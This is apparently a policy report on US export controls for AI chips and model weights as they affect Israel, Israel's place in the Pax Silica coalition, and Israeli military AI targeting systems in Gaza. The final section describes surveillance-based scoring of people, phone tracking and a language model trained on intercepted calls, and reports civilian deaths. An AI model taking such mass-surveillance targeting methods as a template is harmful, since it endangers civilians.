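BIS controlled the transfer of model weights but did not prohibit customers from using a model over the internet, so Globes was too pessimistic about ordinary users when it also warned that Israel would have trouble importing OpenAI's and Google's models.

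The rule was much less strict about Israeli engineers than about Israeli organisations. A first-tier company could let a permanent employee of any nationality work with the weights without a licence. An Israeli at OpenAI in San Francisco could therefore have worked on a model that OpenAI could not share with a company in Israel. This suited the way American companies already use Israeli talent and gave them another reason to move Israeli engineers to California.

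### Whether weak laws explain Israel's place

The White House described the 18 partners as having "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors aligned with American security interests. Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the test for the exception on model weights as a low risk that the technology would be diverted to somewhere Washington had not approved. Neither the White House's summary nor BIS's announcement mentions Israel, and the regulation lists the favoured countries without explaining the choice. No American official appears to have given a public reason for Israel's exclusion.

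Globes attributed Israel's second-tier placement to its lack of laws against technology leakage that met American standards. The two governments had started to address this through the technology dialogue that Biden and Lapid began in July 2022. According to Globes, the United States agreed to the dialogue, and in return Israel agreed to consider ways to prevent leaks. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, the science minister, and Eyal Hulata, the head of Israel's National Security Council, led the Israeli side. The work required new legislation, but the Israeli government fell and nobody continued the work.

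The investment screening law that Lapid's cabinet requested that October seems to have ended the same way, since the coalition lost an election three weeks later. Israel's economy ministry did not dispute Globes' explanation. It replied that it was working on "legislative tools that will meet current US standards", and so came close to admitting that the existing tools did not meet them.

But the explanation fits other second-tier countries poorly. Poland is a NATO member and applies the same EU regulation on dual-use exports as Germany, which was in the first tier. A missing law therefore cannot be the reason Poland was excluded from that tier, although enforcement differs between EU countries and officials may have trusted German customs more than Polish customs. In total, 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the EU's 27 had quotas.

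The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 first-tier countries as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China. That would fit Israel's exclusion, given its record of arms sales to China and Chinese investment. But Lithuania was also placed in the second tier, even though it had let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021 and suffered Chinese trade restrictions as a result. A defence treaty with the United States was not the criterion either, since Poland has one through NATO and was in the second tier, while Ireland and Taiwan have none and were in the first.

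The most likely explanation for Israel's place in the second tier is that US officials wanted to keep the list of countries with unlimited access short. Harithas (2025), who analysed the rule for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, identifies the diversion of chips to China as one of its main concerns, and each country with unlimited access would have been another possible route. Israel's legal gaps probably counted against it, but closing them might not have been enough to move it to the first tier. Its placement is also weak evidence that Washington still held the Phalcon and Harpy disputes against it, because Poland and Portugal were in the second tier too and had no comparable history.

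### The end of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Industry and American allies had protested against the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes the decision as a move from broad licensing towards controls aimed at particular risks. The Israel Innovation Authority aimed to get Israel first-tier treatment under the replacement.

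The Diffusion Rule's successor took a year and a half to appear and has no first tier. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally repealed that rule and its worldwide licence requirement. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five additional countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Israel is not one of them. BIS could still create a new list of favoured countries, but the first tier referred to in the Innovation Authority's goal does not currently exist.

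The new rule also abolished the control on model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client notice from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The United States therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights, which would be the most valuable product of a joint AI project. The project's members could not rely on American export law to keep the weights from an Israeli organisation, so they would have to agree on their own rules about who could hold them.

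### What applies to chips for Israel now

Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries that BIS considers risky. Israel is in one of these groups. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* explains that the October 2023 chip rule exempted two of these countries, Israel and Cyprus, because they were also in a more trusted group. If BIS restored that exemption along with the requirements, American companies can again ship advanced chips to most Israeli buyers without a licence. Israel would then have easier access than the Diffusion Rule would have given it, and Washington would treat it much like Germany on ordinary chip sales.

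A licence is still necessary if the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese. This would apply to Huawei's Israeli subsidiary, Toga Networks.

The November rule extends this restriction to rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that giving a foreign customer access to computers over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a notice by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide more than 12 million units of computing power, about 330 B200s, to companies with Chinese parents. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot split a large customer among several buildings to get around the limit. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social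 networks use to recommend products and posts.

An Israeli operator that already sells Chinese customers more than this has until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS has also warned that, where governments tolerate evasion, it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements, or downgrade their countries in the American export control system.

The changes have also reduced Israel's incentive to pass the technology-protection law that the 2022 talks were meant to produce. Under the Diffusion Rule, Israel could have doubled its quota by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States, and a similar arrangement would have let Israeli companies become approved operators. If Israel can now buy chips without a quota, the United States has no extra supply to offer in return for a new law. It can still threaten to cut off Israel's access, but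 it has said it would do that to countries that tolerate evasion, not to countries whose laws have gaps.

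## Israel in Pax Silica, the US-led AI supply-chain coalition

Eleven months after the Biden administration left Israel out of the first tier for AI chips, the Trump administration made Israel a founding member of Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. In 2026 Israel also signed a technology statement with the United States and a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Neither document is legally binding, and nor is the Pax Silica declaration. All three show that Washington wants Israel in its economic bloc, but it has also admitted countries it does not trust to receive AI chips without a licence.

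### What the members signed

In the short founding declaration, the signatories mostly affirm, recognise or encourage things (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to work together on everything AI needs, from refined minerals and chips to data centres and fibre-optic cables. They list "frontier foundation models" among these areas, but they do not promise to train one together, and they name no project, budget or deadline.

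The signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner, so a government cannot use its signature to claim American chips or models. They also stress the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so each government enforces its existing laws. Israel could do this without adding model weights to its export controls or giving its investment committee authority over technology companies.

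Official copies of the *Pax Silica Declaration* differ in their wording on investment. In the Australian copy, the members intend to strengthen security cooperation by "cooperating on investment security", while the copy on a Lithuanian government website has "enhancing investment security". Israel could cooperate just by telling Washington about a suspicious Chinese bid. Enhancing investment security would presumably mean improving its own screening, which still doesn't cover most purchases of Israeli technology companies. Neither version sets a standard that Israel would have to meet.

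The declaration does not name China, but its signatories object to overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices", which are common American complaints about Chinese industry. They set no conditions for joining and no procedure for inspecting or expelling a member.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the research group ORF America, describes the coalition as a hub with spokes. Every member signs the same declaration, and the United States then makes separate agreements with members according to what each can supply. Bean thinks the coalition is the best available way to secure AI supply chains but found few tangible results after the June 2026 summit. Because the declaration requires so little of members, the separate agreements are better evidence of what the United States wants from a particular country.

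### When Israel joined

Accounts differ on whether Israel signed at the launch of Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Heidlage and Kolluru, in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, told clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia that five countries signed alongside the United States, and that Israel, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part without signing. The Australian government's record, dated the day after the launch, lists Israel as one of seven signatories, with Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, lists the same seven.

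The Australian record settles who signed the declaration, since Australia signed it too. The consultants may have worked from an incomplete early list. Israel sent Avi Simhon, the prime minister's economic adviser, who called its presence a "badge of honor" for the country and its high-tech industry, according to JNS.

### How the coalition grew

The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026 and India in February. India had not taken part in the launch, and *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) says few had expected it to sign so quickly. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* later listed 15 members, including Greece, the Philippines and three Nordic countries.

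More members joined at the June summit in Washington. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama, as well as Greece, which the Lowy Institute had already listed as a member. The Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Italy joined in July, and by August ITIF counted 25 signatories. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which probably matches ITIF's count because Taiwan takes part without signing.

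Membership is a poor guide to which countries matter most for AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but sources told Heidlage and Kolluru that two founding members had asked to limit its role at the launch. Forethought would make Canada a founder of a joint frontier project, but Canada attended the launch only as an observer, and Bean reports criticism that the coalition still excludes it. Kazakhstan does not produce core AI technology but can supply critical minerals.

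### The US–Israel statement of January 2026

Israel reached a separate agreement with the United States five weeks after the launch of Pax Silica. On 16 January 2026 the two governments issued a statement on a "strategic partnership" in AI, research and critical technologies, which they called a cornerstone of Pax Silica (*Joint Statement of the United States and Israel*, Jewish Virtual Library, 2026).

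The two governments intend to cooperate in these fields:

- AI, including its use in healthcare, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, with joint training programmes and shared platforms for basic and applied research.
- Semiconductors, by expanding research projects that already involve companies from both countries.
- Robotics and materials science.
- Energy, including battery storage and the management of power grids.
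- Space, where they already work together under the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement on civilian space exploration.

The two governments' statement mostly lists subjects in which Israeli and American researchers already cooperate. It sets no targets and does not mention frontier models, computing power or access to chips. "Autonomous systems" could cover military drones as well as delivery robots, but nothing in the statement concerns weapons.

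The governments list the protection of sensitive research first among their areas for cooperation. They promise to work more closely on research security and speak of a "renewed focus" on protecting sensitive technologies. The Biden–Lapid dialogue of 2022 was supposed to produce an Israeli law on this subject. The new statement is vaguer and names no technology that needs protection, no vetting procedure and no deadline for Israel to change anything. Any part of the partnership that needs new legislation must wait until the country concerned has passed it, and neither government commits to doing so.

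The two governments also want to integrate Israel's research and technology sector as a secure "Pax Silica node", but they do not explain what a node is. It could be a physical site, and Project Spire, the AI hub proposed for the Negev, would be an obvious candidate if it goes ahead. It could equally be a new name for Israel's existing laboratories and companies. An entire sector would be harder to secure than a single site with guards and access rules, because it includes small start-ups that have never dealt with classified work.

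The Joint Economic Development Group, an existing forum for economic talks between the two countries, is to steer the partnership. The finance ministry has usually led the Israeli side of these talks. It feared that strict screening would drive investors away from high-tech, so it is unlikely to press for tighter protection of research. The defence ministry, which licenses military know-how, has no stated role.

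Under its final paragraph, the January statement is an "expression of intent" that creates no legal rights or obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Political commitments of this kind can still matter. American military aid and the 2005 understanding on arms exports to China also rest on them, but those arrangements had specific sums or penalties behind them, and the January statement has neither.

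Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica, signed the US-Israel joint statement at the City of David, an archaeological site in the part of Jerusalem that most governments regard as occupied. The venue suited Israel's government but would have been awkward for many other members of the coalition. In his speech at the ceremony, *Signing of the U.S.-Israel Joint Statement (Pax Silica Framework)*, Helberg praised Israeli cybersecurity, chip design and medicine, and said that a country of under ten million people had built an economy and a security capacity out of proportion to its size. He also thanked Erez Askal, the head of Israel's AI Directorate, for completing the agreement without the usual bureaucratic delays.

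The agreement could be reached quickly because it required so little. Requiring Israel to add model weights to its export controls, or to report the Chinese shareholders of its AI companies, would have taken months of negotiation with several ministries. Helberg's speech did not mention protecting the technology the two countries would share, apart from a passage on the reliability of supply chains.

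### The summit of June 2026

Representatives of 35 countries and regions attended the second Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. During the summit, Askal presented Israel's cyber offer at the Israeli embassy. Askal also joined Helberg and Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, for what Helberg called the first three-way economic dialogue between the United States, Israel and the UAE. Helberg linked it to the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which the UAE and other Arab states established relations with Israel.

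The State Department announced several projects, most of them unrelated to frontier AI. They include a workforce programme with Stanford University called the Foundry School and an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. The project most relevant to leaks is PaxPass, a system for moving AI-related goods through ports and customs faster, which will start in Panama. Jewish Insider reports that the US has committed $50 million to it. Bean points out that tracking shipments in real time could also help enforce export controls on finished AI chips. Such tracking could show that a crate of chips had left its declared route, but it would not follow the chips once the buyer had installed them, which is when the risk of re-export begins.

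Thirty-five countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which governments can sign without joining Pax Silica. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the statement favours policies that promote growth over strict regulation of AI.

Membership in Pax Silica does not necessarily bring access to the best American models. Helberg also said at the summit that Washington took a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing them, so that attackers would not use them against friends and partners (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). He did not suggest that members would get the models earlier than other countries.

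### The San Francisco Declaration

The coalition became more specific about security on 15 November 2026, when the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes it in detail, based on the State Department's press release. The declaration refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

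The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, components, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could give that actor a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or could threaten national or economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, terminals, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about hostile control of these systems and exposure of the data that passes through them.

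This description would have covered all the main disputes between Israel and the United States over China. It defines a technology as sensitive based on the harm it could do in the wrong hands, wherever it was developed, so the Phalcon radar would qualify even without American parts. The Chinese-operated terminal in Haifa would count as critical infrastructure. The description also covers an engineer's knowledge of how to train a model, which Israel's export law leaves largely uncontrolled unless the work has a military purpose.

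The members agreed only on which technologies are sensitive, and each still decides how to protect them. They call for stronger enforcement of national policies, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration does not create treaty-like obligations or trade bans. If an Israeli engineer left a joint project and explained its training methods to a Chinese company, the other nine governments could say that Israel had failed to protect a technology that all the members had defined as sensitive. They could not require Israel to prosecute, and an Israeli prosecutor might find that the engineer had broken no law.

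The members plan five working groups, on these subjects:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the adoption of AI in important industries;
- cooperation across the AI supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The security group is the natural place to work out rules for model weights and training methods. Investment screening is not the named subject of any group. The innovation group could work against tighter rules, since governments often see investment screening and export licences as burdens on innovation.

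Israel's government presented the declaration mainly as a security agreement. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes preventing unauthorised transfers and leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central aim. Askal called the approach "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries work together to protect their technology and depend less on outside suppliers. Askal offered Israel's experience in defence and cyber, and its new National AI Institute as a model for putting AI to practical use. Askal proposed no change to Israeli law in the published remarks.

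Combs reports that the UAE welcomed the declaration on the same grounds, as a way to safeguard sensitive AI technology. All ten governments can support that aim without giving anything up until the working groups propose specific measures. If Israel then agreed to control model weights or to screen investments in AI companies, that would be the first new safeguard to result from its membership.

### The draft letter about China's rival organisation

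Washington has considered making Pax Silica membership more demanding. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that it had 38 members a month later.

On 16 August Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, in a report The Jerusalem Post republished as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft called the Pax Silica signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and said a country that signed could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with those of the United States. The draft did not name China, but a US official confirmed that countries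 joining the Chinese organisation would face exclusion.

Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents, and there is no public sign that it has since sent the letter. Kazakhstan, the one country known to have joined both organisations, was still in both in late October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. If Washington had delivered its warning privately, it had not enforced it by then.

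By RUSI's count, Israel is not a member of WAICO, and its government does not appear to have commented on the organisation. The letter would therefore not require Israel to give anything up. It would also do little about the risks that Israel's record raises. Israel's arms deals with China in the 1990s and the alleged private sale of loitering munitions did not depend on membership of a Chinese organisation. The draft's condition, as Reuters reports it, would not stop members from trading with China, and Israel's trade with China reached a record level in 2025.

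### The bills in Congress

Congress could give the partnership the money and legal authority that the January statement lacks. In June, FDD promoted two amendments to the annual defence bill for 2027, one for joint defence research and the other for a US–Israel AI centre in the United States.

Senators introduced a bill for a centre in 2021, before Pax Silica existed. One of the sponsors was Marco Rubio, who as secretary of state would now be responsible for creating the centre. That bill did not become law, and neither of the newer amendments appears to have done so by early December 2026. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, and any proposal it has not passed when its term ends in early January must start again in the next Congress.

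If the centre were at an American laboratory, visiting Israeli researchers would work under American security rules and export law, and the laboratory could keep its most sensitive files on computers that never leave the building. Joint research in Israel would rely on Israeli vetting and law. Either amendment would be a stronger sign of American commitment than the January statement, because officials would have a legal basis for the work and Congress could fund it. But joint research on a particular problem would still be a much smaller step than sharing the weights of a frontier model.

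### Whether membership shows that Washington trusts Israel

There is a reasonable case that the US administration does not regard Israel mainly as a route for technology to reach China. Israel was one of only six countries that signed with the United States on the first day, got its own agreement within five weeks and belongs to the smaller group that signed the San Francisco Declaration. Helberg also told the Financial Times that Israel and the UAE had built successful technology sectors with American technology, and cited them as evidence that the coalition does not serve American interests alone. The administration would hardly have chosen Israel as an example if it saw the country mainly as a route to China.

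However, Singapore has almost the same credentials as Israel. It signed on the first day and again in San Francisco on 15 November. Four days later the Commerce Department's new chip rule came into force, with Singapore among the high-risk destinations that need a licence. The State Department runs Pax Silica while the Commerce Department controls chip exports, so a valued coalition partner can evidently still be treated as a high-risk destination for chips. Israel's signature therefore does not show that US export-control officials have stopped worrying about its record.

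Qatar's membership supports the same conclusion. Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar's capital, in September 2025, and four months later Qatar joined a coalition that already included Israel. Helberg told Jewish Insider that the two countries had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". That is a sensible basis for trade in minerals and chips, which doesn't require friendship, but it would be a poor one for a project whose members had to share their most valuable secrets.

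Israel was most likely admitted early because its talent and cyber companies were useful to a coalition that wanted to cover the whole AI industry, it was politically close to the Trump administration, and it could join quickly. Its history of technology transfers to China was no obstacle because the declaration gave it no new access to American technology. If membership had included model weights, American officials would have had a reason to examine that history. There is no public evidence that they did so before admitting Israel.

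### How the UAE's terms differ

The UAE is a useful comparison because Washington has also worried about its links to China. The UAE joined Pax Silica a month after Israel and, like Israel, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The two countries differ mainly in separate arrangements over chips.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Heidlage and Kolluru report that the UAE pledged to align its national security regulations with American standards. G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the plan, had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. That limit is almost nine times the number of chips in Israel's national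 supercomputer, and the GB300 is a newer model.

Israel has promised less than the UAE and has easier access to chips. If the old exemption for Israel is back in force, most Israeli buyers need no licence for advanced chips, while Emirati buyers do. On paper, that makes Israel the more trusted of the two, but it also means that Washington cannot attach licence conditions to sales to those Israeli buyers. It can ask the Emirati company G42 who uses its chips and refuse the next shipment if the answer is unsatisfactory. To get the same information from an Israeli data centre, it would have to rely on the operator's goodwill or impose a new restriction on a close ally.

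The UAE also had stronger reasons than Israel to accept conditions. It has the money and energy for very large data centres but depends on American chips to fill them. Israel mainly contributes engineers, many of whom already work for American companies, and it has no data-centre project of comparable size that Washington could hold up. Israel became a founding member of Pax Silica without having to pass new laws. An allied AI project would give the other members more leverage, because Israel would want access to the model and they could make that access depend on such laws.

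## How Israel's military has used AI to select targets in Gaza

Since November 2023, Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists about software that helped the army choose which buildings and people to bomb in Gaza. They say that people checked targets hurriedly and that the rules permitted many civilian deaths. The military says that people examine and approve every target. No independent investigator appears to have inspected the software or its records, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous testimony, official statements and lectures by officers who worked on such systems.

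The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a Gaza health ministry count of more than 72,000 Palestinian deaths by February 2026. A month earlier, Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000.

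### The Gospel, which proposes buildings

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical targets. Israel's armed forces (IDF, 2024) write that the system combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and points analysts to objects that may be linked to an armed group. The army first used it in a 2021 operation in Gaza. Under the army's rules, an analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike it.

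+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, is based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One former officer said a person looked over each target but did not need to spend much time on it. Another source, who had worked in the army's targeting division, said the staff felt judged by the number of targets they produced.

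The software allowed the army to produce many more targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, the army struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021. The Gospel may not have proposed all of them, but intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the air force had run out of targets with military value within a few weeks.

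The target file for a private home gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. One source said that under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", the army could strike any target on file if it expected to kill no more than five civilians.

### Lavender, which scores people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on accounts from six intelligence officers who served during the war and had used AI to produce targets. They said Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

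A 2021 book by the officer who then commanded Unit 8200 describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. In the book, the machine could raise a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or for often changing phones or addresses. In a lecture in February 2023, the unit's head of AI described software "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed the lecture and believes the software was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

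The method in the lecture is called positive-unlabelled learning. The developers give the software data on known militants and on a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. It finds traits common among the militants and looks for them in everyone else. Because the data doesn't identify anyone as certainly a civilian, the software can easily wrongly treat a trait that militants share with their relatives or neighbours as a sign of membership. The officers said Lavender had wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people with the same name as a militant. Some traits, such as changing phones and addresses, are also less useful in war because families fleeing bombs do the same.

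Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the article calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man.

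The officers gave different figures for the civilian deaths the army permitted. One said up to 20 for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and then rose again. The limit for a senior commander could exceed 100. The number of people marked is therefore the best-supported figure, while the 20 seconds come from one officer's account of their own work.

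### The tools that track people and phones

The army used several tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", to find the people Lavender had marked. An officer entered a list of names, and the program tracked their phones and sent an alert when someone on the list entered their family home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

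One source told +972 Magazine that they had added about 1,200 people to the list on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from following a phone that a militant had given to a son, a brother or a stranger, whose home the army then bombed.

Another tool estimated how many civilians remained in an area. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to show how many people had obeyed the order to leave the north. Human Rights Watch warns that locations based on phone masts are imprecise, and that Israel had cut off the electricity people needed to charge their phones. A block where many people's phones had run out of power could therefore look empty to a commander choosing what weapon to use there.

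### The language model trained on intercepted calls

Unit 8200 has also built a large language model for spoken Arabic. The project's leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, described it in a public lecture in 2024, and three Israeli security sources later confirmed it to +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the training data contained about 100 billion words, partly from intercepted conversations. Most of the callers were not suspected of anything, but their everyday calls were useful because very little spoken Arabic is written down online.

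An analyst would ask the model a question, such as whether two people had ever met, and receive an answer drawn from many intercepts. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the sources did not know exactly how the army would use it. Language models also produce made-up answers, as Ori Goshen, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, acknowledged to the reporters. An analyst using the model therefore has to check that the original record exists, whereas a database search would show it.

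This system matters most for a joint frontier project, although its training data were small compared with the trillions of words used to train a frontier model. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model. After the war began, the unit called up reservists who worked on language models at companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said that they brought knowledge previously available only to "a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". AI21 Labs employees also worked on the model during their reserve duty. Reservists from a joint project could similarly bring its training methods into the army.

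Former British and American security officials told the reporters that Israeli intelligence takes greater risks with AI than their own services do, although the CIA and British agencies are developing similar tools.

### How the military answers

The Guardian published the military's longest reply to the Lavender investigation as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the IDF said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

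In its June 2024 account, which it updated in October 2026, the military also says that neither tool can be the only basis for a target. It says its rules require an analyst to make an independent assessment and a commander to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians.

Some of this appears to conflict with what Israeli officers said before the controversy. The 2023 lecture described software that does predict who is a militant. On 2 November 2023 the military's spokesperson said the Gospel allowed the army "to produce targets at a fast pace", but the military now says its tools do not generate targets. The difference may be partly a matter of wording, since a suggestion becomes a target only after somebody approves it.

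The two accounts could otherwise both be true, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did under pressure to find more targets. Computer records of how long each analyst spent on each person could show which account is closer to normal practice, but the military has not published any.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% of them did not belong to an armed group, it wrongly marked 3,700. At 20 seconds per person, one officer would have needed about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to check the whole list. The officers said they checked only whether the target was male, so the check would not have caught a man marked by mistake.

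The figure of 3,700 needs several assumptions:

- The sample must have been representative. If it contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere between about 7% and 13%, which gives roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.
- The error rate must have stayed the same when the army lowered the threshold. B. said that this happened on days without enough targets, and that 37,000 was the peak. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so the error rate at the peak was probably higher.
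- The staff who checked the sample must have known who really belonged to an armed group. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers also counted such people as Hamas operatives, they would have missed some of the errors.

Israel's own estimate of Hamas's size, which +972 Magazine gives as about 30,000 members, suggests that the sample may have understated Lavender's error rate. If 90% of the people Lavender marked were militants, it had found 33,300, more than Hamas's estimated membership. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference. Otherwise, the list must have included more civilians than the sample suggested, or the army was using a broader definition of a militant.

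The 3,700 figure counts people who were marked, and not all of them were killed, because the army never found some and did not attack others. The limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths was a maximum for each strike, so it cannot be multiplied by the whole list to estimate how many civilians died. Doing so would give between 555,000 and 740,000 deaths, many times the recorded total, so the army cannot have come close to the limit for most of the people on the list.

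The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, called E., said that the army carried out mass strikes on junior militants only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and added tens of thousands of people to the tracking programs a few weeks later. If E. is right, automatic listing endangered far fewer of the 37,000.

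### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The IDF and its critics largely agree that a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target, even at home. They disagree about how an army may establish membership. Human Rights Watch argues that a score based on contacts and habits reverses the presumption that people are civilians. The law sets no acceptable percentage of errors, and human analysts make mistakes too, so the legal question is whether somebody seriously examined any doubt about each target, which checking only the target's sex would not do.

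Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The IDF says that commanders assess this separately for every strike. The officers described a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for every junior militant, whatever his importance. If they are right, the army was breaking its own rules, because nobody weighed the value of killing a particular man against the lives of the family around him. By comparison, US forces fighting Islamic State typically allowed no civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander, according to Peter Gersten, an American general quoted by +972 Magazine. A strike that might kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

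Armed forces must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, including in their choice of time and weapon. The officers said the army usually attacked marked men at night, when their families were at home, because the men were easiest to find then. Three officers said it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive ones. The IDF replied that pilots can drop unguided bombs precisely and that the clear majority of its munitions were guided. American intelligence had estimated in December 2023 that about 45% were unguided, which would leave a small majority guided and is consistent with the officers' claim about junior targets.

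Ben Daniel, who worked on some of +972's investigations, thinks this strike-by-strike review misses the main problem. He argues that an army that can produce thousands of targets can approve each attack as proportionate and still kill an enormous number of people, because no one considers the total at any stage. He calls the result genocide, a charge Israel rejects. *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, from the Lieber Institute, the centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, also presents these tools as part of an erosion of civilian protection.

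### Whether the software or the rules did the harm

David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against blaming the software, telling The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules". Much of the testimony supports this view, because it describes policies that did not require AI. Commanders decided to treat every junior militant as a target, set the permitted number of civilian deaths, chose cheap bombs and attacked people at home. They also ordered strikes on what the army calls power targets, such as high-rise blocks and public buildings, which made up half of the targets in the first five days of the war. Sources said these strikes were meant to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, while the military said that each attack had a legitimate military target.

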